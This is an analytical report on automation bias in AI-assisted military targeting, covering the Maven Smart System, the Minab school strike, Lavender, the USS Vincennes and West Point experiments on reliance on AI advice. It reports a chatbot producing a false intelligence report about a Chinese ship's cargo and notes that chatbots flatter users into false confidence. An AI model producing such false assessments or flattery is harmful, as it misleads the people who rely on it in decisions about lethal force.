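# Training Military Commanders to Resist Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Targeting: Standards and Exercises

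## How AI reaches the commander who approves a strike

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find possible targets, rank them and recommend weapons. In the United States a human commander still approves the strike, and American officials present that approval as the protection against the software's mistakes. Automation bias weakens this protection. People who work with a machine tend to give its advice, or the absence of an alert, more weight than the machine's reliability and the other evidence warrant. Whether a force can train commanders to resist this bias, and test them against a published standard, depends first on what commanders do and see when they approve a strike.

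The U.S. military defines targeting as selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which covers operations involving more than one military service, divides this work into a cycle of six phases. Officers still learn the phases under the same names, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026).

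### One target through the six phases

Suppose the target is a fuel depot supplying an enemy airfield. In phase one, before anyone studies the depot, the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, issues objectives and targeting guidance. The guidance sets priorities, criteria for identifying a target and limits on what subordinates may do. It also determines whether the commander will approve the target list personally or delegate approval.

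In phase two, intelligence analysts and targeteers (specialists who turn intelligence into proposals for attack) study the enemy's fuel supply as a system. They ask how much the airfield depends on this depot, what reserves the enemy holds, and how long repairs would take. They collect the answers in an electronic target folder. Once the folder reaches a set level of detail, the depot goes on a list of candidate targets.

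The next checks are vetting, which is optional, and validation, which is compulsory. In vetting, the national intelligence agencies review what the place is and what it does. The commander asks for this where there is a high risk that the staff have mischaracterised a target, or where civilians may use it too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would overload the agencies. If the agencies express doubt, the commander still has the authority to strike. In validation, a board or similar body confirms that the depot fits the commander's guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. The staff judge advocate, the commander's legal adviser, advises on both. The staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. The commanders of the air, land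 and sea components then nominate validated targets, and planners merge the nominations into one draft list in order of priority.

In phase three, weaponeers work out which weapon, and how many, would produce the desired damage. Trained and certified staff follow a set procedure to predict civilian harm, called a collateral damage estimate. If the likely harm exceeds a limit set for the region, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Doctrine rules out authorising a strike on the estimated number alone.

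The commander decides in phase four, usually after a meeting of senior staff called the Joint Targeting Coordination Board. The commander can approve the draft list, approve it with changes or reject it. By then, targeteers have reduced each folder to a short brief. Planners have combined the briefs with the weapon calculations, collateral damage estimates and expected losses, and have presented the resulting plan to the component commander. The joint force commander normally hears a summary of that plan, which operations and intelligence officers deliver together. It explains why these targets come first and what the attacks should achieve.

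Phase four has no step in which the commander checks the imagery behind the conclusion that the tanks hold fuel. The staff settled that question in phase two, which may have been long before, since regional commands maintain target databases for their contingency plans in peacetime. The procedure lets the intelligence agencies raise their concerns again before the decision, especially where much time has passed since validation. A commander who hears no objection has a list, a rationale and a set of estimates, and must judge from those whether to ask for more.

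In phase five, after approval, units plan their missions and the staff watch for changes. They must confirm that the depot is at the location recorded in the folder and that striking it still serves the objective. In phase six, combat assessment, analysts judge the damage to the target, the performance of the weapons and any harm to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

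The depot is a case of deliberate targeting, in which forces strike planned targets from a list. This process is slow for air attack. Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put the doctrinal timeline at 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's missions, with hundreds of targets in a typical cycle. In *Beyond Targeting* (2026), they want AI to shorten that timeline.

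Dynamic targeting deals with targets that forces find or approve at short notice, usually within the current 24 hours, such as a missile launcher that appears on a road and cannot be left for three days. It follows a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Fix" means establishing the launcher's identity and exact position, and the decision to attack falls in the "target" step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour as in deliberate targeting but accept that the staff may know less about the target before the strike. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete the whole sequence by itself, with a much shorter approval process. Deliberate and dynamic targeting also overlap, because planners may prepare an attack on a launcher days ahead without knowing when it will appear, and then carry it out dynamically.

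Deliberate and dynamic targeting expose a commander to different errors. A mistake on a deliberate target list may be old and look settled because several people have already handled it. In a dynamic strike, the mistake may be only minutes old, and the commander has little time to look for it. If AI shortens the 72-hour cycle, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope, commanders will also have less time to reconsider deliberate targets, unless they use the time saved for checking.

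### Where AI enters: the Maven Smart System

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

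AI is first used in detection, where computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video for objects of interest and mark each one with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts are still responsible for reviewing and validating the labels. The military wanted this technology because it collected far more imagery than people could review. One commercial satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery.

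The software also fuses data. In 2024 it put 179 separate sources on one map at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The Pentagon's AI chief counts "six, eight, ten" older systems that Maven has replaced (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Fusion saves time, but it may also hide disagreements between sources that an officer could once see by comparing printouts from two terminals.

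AI can next help rank targets and match them with forces to strike them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that such systems can report likely threats to a corps-level officer, suggest an order for attacking them and name the units best placed to do it. In Maven, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets for a strike, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to target. After a human approves, the software can send the target data and the firing order directly to an artillery unit.

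The latest addition to the system is large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They let analysts question the data in ordinary English, search documents, find patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first such model in the system. In 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon moved to make its vendors remove Claude from their military products, and Anthropic went to court. The model behind a summary may therefore change while the screen looks the same, which matters to anyone who has learned from experience how far to trust the summaries. More tools are on the way. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on software agents meant to give commanders new options almost immediately.

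Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, places AI at much the same points in the Army's own targeting method and adds damage assessment at the end. He thinks the doctrine lags behind the technology and wants it to specify where a human must intervene. Most of the tasks above come before the commander's decision in the six phases. The commander's brief may therefore rest on a machine's detection, an analyst's acceptance of it and a machine's ranking, all summarized in a few lines about a fuel depot.

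Public figures on Maven mostly concern speed. In exercises, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the work of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets, a number CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gives the same first-day figure and a total above 2,000 within the first week. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that by September the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, was citing 13,000 targets in 38 days.

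A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but commanders do not decide at that pace, since they approve lists, can delegate, and may have had many of the first day's targets on file beforehand. The totals also do not separate AI's contribution from that of extra aircraft and munitions. More importantly, they cover only strikes, not how many machine proposals analysts or commanders turned down or how many wrong ones they let through. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence is about tempo and staffing.

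The Maven Smart System is no longer experimental. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg, 2026) found it in use at every combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations. On 9 March, a memorandum from the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered officials to make it a program of record, a formal acquisition program with stable funding, by the end of the fiscal year in September (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Marine Corps widened its licences from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*) and opened the system to all its commands and organisations (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In November, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*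 (Harper, 2026) reported that the Coast Guard wants it too. Any training requirement would therefore have to reach well beyond a small group of specialists.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, which means it gives people information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman gives the example of a weapon with an AI-enabled sensor that detects movement and fires automatically. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, in American service since the 1980s, can also engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators switch them to that mode.

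Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the "kill chain" (the steps from identifying a target to striking it) from AI that controls it. He regards appropriate human judgement over the use of force as the standard that matters. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, stated the official position in March 2026, saying "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

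The distinction accurately describes who holds the authority. A commander can refuse a Maven recommendation and remains responsible for accepting it. The distinction's practical effect depends on how the commander uses that authority. A commander who approved every proposal without reading it would still be making the final decision, but the strikes would include the same errors as if the software had fired on its own.

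### Doctrine, standards and the missing evidence

Armed forces use doctrine, training standards and certification to turn expectations into things people must be able to do. Doctrine is officially approved guidance on how a force operates, and the basis for its training; the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a "common frame of reference" for military problems. A training standard is a published statement of a task, the conditions for performing it and the measures for passing. Certification is a formal finding, valid for a set period, that a person meets the standard.

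Students on the Joint Targeting School's ten-day staff course must score at least 80 per cent on each of two examinations, with one retake allowed. Their certificate of completion records that they knew the material when they took the course. Joint doctrine also expects certified people to prepare collateral damage estimates and to measure the exact coordinates at which weapons are aimed. But its account of phase four of the targeting cycle sets no certification requirement for the officer who approves the target list.

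That gap drew less notice when a staff of 2,000 stood between the sensors and the commander. Since then, staffs have shrunk and target lists have grown. In the first weeks of the Iran war, a strike hit a school in Minab, which Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, connected with the wider debate about AI in targeting. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The official position is still that a commander decides. If the commander is the safeguard, there should be evidence that he or she can perform that check.

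## What automation bias is and which targeting errors it explains

Whether a commander can perform that check depends partly on why people stop checking machines. Psychologists studied this question in the 1990s, when airline pilots had begun to supervise computers that did much of the flying. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot with this bias reads the computer's answer and stops looking at the other instruments.

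For targeting, automation bias needs the wider definition used so far, which also covers giving the absence of an alert more weight than the evidence warrants. The bias leads to commission errors, in which someone acts on a wrong machine recommendation, and to omission errors, in which someone fails to act or check because the machine raised no alert. A commander who approves a strike on a dairy because software labelled its tanks as military fuel has made a commission error. Patriot crews made the same kind of error in 2003 when they fired on friendly aircraft that the system had classified as missiles. If the tanks do hold military fuel but a clinic has opened beside them, and nobody checks the area because no warning appeared, that is an omission error.

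### How much weight a recommendation deserves

The definition depends on how much reliance the software's output warrants, and a hypothetical example shows how to calculate this. Suppose a region has 1,000 industrial sites, of which 20 are military fuel depots. Detection software correctly marks 18 of the depots, but it also mistakenly marks 49 of the other 980 sites, or 5 per cent. Of the 67 marked sites, only 18, or 27 per cent, are depots.

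The software is right about 95 per cent of all the sites, and an officer who has heard that number may treat each mark as 95 per cent certain. The correct calculation starts with the odds before the software ran, which were 20 depots to 980 other sites, or 1 to 49. The software marks 90 per cent of real depots and 5 per cent of other sites, so a mark makes the odds 18 times higher. They become 18 to 49, which is a 27 per cent chance that the site is a depot. A mark is strong evidence, but depots are so rare that the staff need more before they treat a marked site as a confirmed depot.

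The same arithmetic applies when the software does not mark a site. It left 933 sites unmarked and only two of those are depots, so the lack of a mark is very good evidence that a site is not a depot. But if nobody built the software to check whether a site's file is ten years out of date, the lack of a mark is no evidence about that. The software would give no warning whether the file was current or not, so the likelihood ratio is one and the odds that the file is out of date should not change.

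Relying on a machine is therefore not in itself a bias. If a system is right more often than an officer, the officer who follows it will sometimes be wrong but will still do better than a colleague who ignores it. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting or rejecting advice according to how reliable it is in the case at hand.

### Why people stop checking

Checking a label by opening the depot's folder and comparing old images with new ones may take half an hour, while accepting it takes a click. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people using large language models spent less and less time checking the answers. Some followed the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

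When a machine does one job well, people also shift their attention to the jobs that still need them, which is usually sensible. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found that monitoring suffers most when one person has several competing tasks, and that experts are affected as well as novices. They also describe people who looked at the instrument that contradicted the machine but failed to take in what it showed. Telling people to look at the evidence will not prevent this kind of error.

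The machine may also seem better informed than any person could be. Maven draws on more sources than one analyst could read, and its output is a neat box or a ranked list that looks the same whether the data behind it is a day or a decade old. Chatbots also tend to agree with the user, and Defense One cites Princeton researchers who found that this flattery gives people false confidence.

Finally, people make less effort when they share a task, and they seem to do so with machines much as they do with colleagues. An analyst may assume that the software has screened out the obvious mistakes, and the validation board may assume that the analyst checked. The commander then sees a target that several people have already approved. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that civilian casualties "often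 came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis was describing military work in general, but he thinks AI that simply copies existing tasks can make the same error happen faster.

### A test, and the errors that resemble automation bias

After a bad strike it is easy to blame the software, or over-trust in it, without showing that either made the difference. An error is probably automation bias if it meets three conditions:

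1. The machine's advice was wrong, or the machine raised no alert where one was needed.
2. Evidence against the advice was within the person's reach in the time available.
3. The person would probably have decided better without the advice.

The third condition is the hardest to establish because an investigator has only one event and cannot compare its outcome with that of a second group doing the same task without the machine, as an experimenter could. The investigator has to reason from how people did the work before the machine was introduced.

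Several other errors can lead to the same wrong strike. Complacency is a failure to monitor a system closely enough. An officer who stops spot-checking detections after six good months is complacent even if the software makes no mistake that day. Complacency overlaps heavily with automation bias, and Parasuraman and Manzey trace both to attention, but automation bias is an error in the decision rather than in the monitoring. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief, can occur without a machine. A commander convinced that the enemy hides fuel near the airfield would accept a villager's tip as readily as a detection by the software. Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting machine advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement.

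Some targeting errors come from bad data. If every record lists a target as a "fuel depot" and no available evidence contradicts it, even a careful officer will get it wrong, and the remedy is to keep better records. Others come from an order to trust the system, because an officer who has been told to accept the output may comply while privately doubting it. Software can also drop options before the commander sees a list, and reading the list carefully won't recover them.

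Training could reduce errors that come from how an officer weighs a recommendation, but not errors that come from an outdated database or a superior's order.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, reports that the strike killed between 157 and 168 people, at least 123 of them children. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile.

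The building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Airwars cites satellite images showing that a wall separated it from the base by 2016, and that the building's coloured walls were visible from above by 2018. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils. American targeting records still listed it as a military facility, and officers at US Central Command used data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the coordinates. At least one American analyst had noticed the change. A Chinese summary of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), says analysts recorded it in 2019 in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

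Press accounts differ on what part AI played. The claim that staff relied on it too much comes mostly from Bloomberg, whose sources took part in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), they said that Maven had recommended the site as a first-day target and that some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much. The software had cut work on the proposed target list from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site. Some Central Command staff had also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, 凤凰网 reports. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

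CNN's sources describe nearly the reverse. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays their account that the Pentagon's target-development platform did alert users to re-verify outdated intelligence, but people ignored the alerts for "expediency". *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had already reported in March that former officials blamed people, and that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets and much less for fixed sites already on a list. The role of Claude, the language model then in Maven, is also uncertain. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) cites sources who said such tools had flagged potential targets for commanders during the war. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not create targets directly but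 worked with Maven to identify points of interest.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff made an omission error by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was current. If Palantir is right about what its software was for, the lack of a warning was not evidence either way. If CNN's sources are right, people overrode a machine's correct warning to save time, which is not automation bias. Both accounts could be true of different people, or of different programs used at the same desk.

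Minab clearly meets the first condition of the test, since the recommendation was wrong. It largely meets the second, because recent imagery and the school's website were easy to find, though the 2019 note was not. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly argues that the use of outdated data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The third condition is doubtful. Without Maven, the staff would have started from the same false database entry, and forces made such mistakes long before AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts misplaced a Yugoslav supply headquarters on the map, and the databases that should have caught the mistake lacked the embassy's current address. Slower work on the Minab list might have given someone time to check, but nobody has shown that it would have. On the public evidence, bad data was the main cause and automation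 bias was a plausible contributor.

The official findings might settle this, but the Pentagon has not released them. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that the preliminary inquiry had called the strike a "targeting error", contradicting President Trump's claim that Iran had hit the school. Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress in May that an outside organisation was leading a fuller investigation and had nearly finished. He also described the school as "an active IRGC base". By July, lawmakers were pressing for the findings to be published (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October, officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and O'Connor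 found the report still unpublished on 26 November. A United Nations fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Reading the recommendation more sceptically would probably not have helped a trained commander catch the error, because the brief, the target folder and the main database would all have agreed. The commander needed to ask when somebody had last looked at the building. With a thousand targets on the first day, a commander could hardly have asked this about each site, but could have set a rule for the whole list, such as refusing any target near homes without a recent image. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But a commander who asks for recent images needs staff who can read them, and The Decoder's *The US military used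 AI to pick thousands of targets* reports Shanahan as saying that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

### The report about a Chinese ship

The second American case is a near miss, and the AI error in it is less disputed. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, the US military began planning to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after circulating an internal intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

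The report was false. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that forces were preparing to board and that CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources.

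This looks like a commission error by the analyst, who passed on a wrong machine assessment. Somebody found the mistake before the boarding, so the military had access to contrary evidence. It is less clear whether the analyst would have done better alone, since people also misread cargo records without a chatbot. The case for automation bias is still stronger here than at Minab, because the machine seems to have introduced the false claim, whereas at Minab it was already in the records.

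The analyst also saw a chatbot's answer, whereas the officers planning the boarding saw an intelligence report, with the authority such reports normally carry. Unless the report disclosed how the analyst had reached the conclusion, an officer trained to be wary of machines might have seen no reason for caution. A commander could still have caught the mistake, because it was a single, extraordinary claim with grave consequences, and there was time to ask what the original intelligence was and whether a second analyst had read it. Those questions work equally well on human mistakes, so a commander can ask them routinely without knowing where a chatbot was involved.

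### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli military system that scores Palestinians in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, according to six Israeli intelligence officers who had used it. Yuval Abraham interviewed them for an April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

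According to Abraham's sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, and then approved its lists for general use. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name and were in effect to treat the system's output as an order. If the same error rate held for the whole list, the system had wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

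The Israeli army denied this. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In December 2024, Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post that Lavender did make predictions. Soldiers said that the army had once required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked with none.

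On Abraham's account, the 20-second review meets the first two conditions for automation bias, because some of the advice was wrong and the raw intelligence that might have exposed the errors was on file. An Israeli intelligence officer gave the Associated Press an example in February 2025. The only incriminating item in several people's profiles was a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals". The officer opened it and found an exam list naming at least 1,000 students.

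But if Abraham's sources are right, the short reviews followed from policy. The officials who approved the lists had an estimate of the error rate and went ahead, so they did not overrate the machine. They decided how many wrongly identified people they were willing to attack, and a course on automation bias does not address that decision. Individual officers may also have trusted Lavender too much, but nobody could tell this from their short reviews, because they were allowed to be quick. A trained officer with time and authority to open the files could have caught some of the errors, as the officer with the spreadsheet did, but one with 20 seconds and instructions to accept the list could have caught very few.

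### The USS Vincennes

O'Connor compares Minab with an earlier American disaster. On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis air defence system. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

Writers on military technology often cite the case as an example of trusting a computer too much. In *Wired for War* (2009), P. W. Singer wrote that the crew believed Aegis over hard data showing that the aircraft was not a fighter, and that nobody in the command team would challenge the computer.

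The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found almost the opposite. Aegis had worked as designed, and its data tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But the crew had told their captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending and that it had transmitted a military code. Fogarty attributed these errors to stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data". After an early report of an F-14, operators had interpreted later data to fit the attack they expected. An operator had also left the identification equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas airport after the airliner took off, so the military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground there.

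On Fogarty's evidence, this was mainly confirmation bias. It fails the first condition of the test because the system's data about the airliner was correct. The system's design may also have contributed. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway examined how Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a distant, descending aircraft. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. That would be an error of trust in the system, though a narrower one than Singer describes.

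Rogers had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. One officer said aloud that it might be a commercial flight. The consoles showed the altitude, and if Rogers had asked an officer to read it out twice, ten seconds apart, he would have learned that the aircraft was climbing. Training in calibrated reliance might have prompted him to ask, but training that taught only suspicion of computers would have given him another reason to believe his crew.

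## What experiments show about officers' reliance on AI advice

Researchers control the advice in an experiment, so they don't have to guess at its effect as accident investigators do. They ask people for a judgement, give them a recommendation that is sometimes wrong, and count how many change their answer. Few researchers have done this with military officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is the closest test, and compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with young civilians.

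### The West Point experiment

The 236 cadets took part in May 2025. All were taking a compulsory course in international relations, whose director emailed 529 students and offered a tiny amount of course credit. The 702 civilians were aged 25 or under and had some university education. Their answers came from a nine-country survey that two of the three researchers had run in 2022.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In the first five test rounds, they could still make out all three features. The last five were harder, and sometimes one feature was completely hidden.

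After giving a first answer, the participant received a recommendation from a "team member", which was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether its source was described as extensively tested and trained for the conditions or as still undergoing testing. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

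Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, where anyone could check the recommendation by looking at the aircraft. They counted switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, and failing to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as counted | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
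| Followed wrong AI advice, wrong-advice trials only, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as counted | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

### Why the denominator matters

The 3.9 per cent figure understates how easily the cadets were misled. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in four rounds out of nine, so about 524 of the easier trials should have included it, close to the 516 in the table. The denominator therefore appears to include the trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. If half of the 516 trials carried wrong advice, as the random assignment implies, the 20 errors came from about 258 trials, a rate of about 8 per cent.

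Kahn and colleagues get almost the same number from a regression on the wrong-advice trials alone, adjusting for practice score, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The cadets' rate is 8.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the civilians' is 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). The cadets still did much better than the civilians, but about one wrong recommendation in 12 misled them, not the one in 26 that a reader would infer from the headline figure.

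Even the 8.3 per cent figure may be low, because it includes cadets who had already misidentified the aircraft and so had no right answer to give up. If participants were as accurate in the test as during practice, wrong advice led cadets to abandon about 11 per cent of their right answers and civilians about 35 per cent. These rates probably also understate reliance in a real targeting cell, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A Maven user sees the yellow box and the image together, and a commander may see only the conclusion. People who never form their own view have less basis for questioning a wrong recommendation.

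The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to use. If the AI's advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' trials, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down correct advice nearly nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes cadets whose first answer was already correct and who kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The numbers do not support their conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

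### Whether military education explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may have made the cadets more careful. The academy teaches all cadets about military technology, decision-making and the basics of AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still under test, while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to the cadets. More of the civilians agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

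But the cadets chose a military career and the academy selected them from its applicants, so they may have been just as hard to mislead on the day they arrived. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues rightly reply that the task of identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, but three years of using chatbots could well change how a person reacts to advice from an "AI algorithm".

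The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice from a source described as extensively tested, so some of the civilians' switching was reasonable. The gap between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, which suggests that skill does not fully explain it. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment probably removed only part of its effect.

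In the regression, neither background in AI nor attitudes to AI predicted the error, which suggests that lessons about AI did not protect the cadets. Other parts of military training, such as practice in making decisions under pressure, may still have had an effect, but researchers would have to vary the training itself to find out.

### Knowledge of AI in the nine-country survey

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would judge it about right. This pattern is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

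The researchers scored each person's background on knowledge, familiarity and experience. Two quiz questions measured knowledge, and only 25 people answered both correctly. Familiarity meant exposure to AI through the news, friends or work, and experience meant programming and using AI products. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

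The curve has the predicted shape, but it includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The fall among the most knowledgeable people could therefore mean that they resist bad advice or that they ignore good advice. That fall is also based on relatively few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale that ran to about 0.9.

A less prominent result from Horowitz and Kahn is better evidence of calibrated reliance. Among people who had done badly during practice, when the algorithm prompted a change, it was for the better about half the time for those with little background in AI and nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with the most.

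The West Point cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the scale, which would put them past the peak of the curve. However, background in AI did not predict errors in the later study. One possible reason is that the regression fitted a straight line, which can miss a relationship that rises and then falls. It is also possible that background in AI offers little protection and that the cadets differed from the civilians for other reasons.

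Skill at the task also affected how people used information about the AI. Participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16 per cent when it was described as still under test. Participants with low scores changed theirs at about the same rate whichever description they had read. An officer who can read the imagery may therefore make better use of a warning about the software than one who knows only about software.

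### What senior officers say about trust

The evidence on more experienced officers is about their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), by Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55, and the services choose their generals and admirals from officers like these.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a product at once to see which change people's opinion of it. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it from one to five. The descriptions varied nine features at random, including the technology's precision, its purpose, who regulated it, the degree of human control and the number of civilian deaths.

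Officers' average trust, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths mattered most, and trust fell to 0.47 when deaths were highest. Trust was about 0.1 higher with international regulation than without it. Officers cared little whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries had it.

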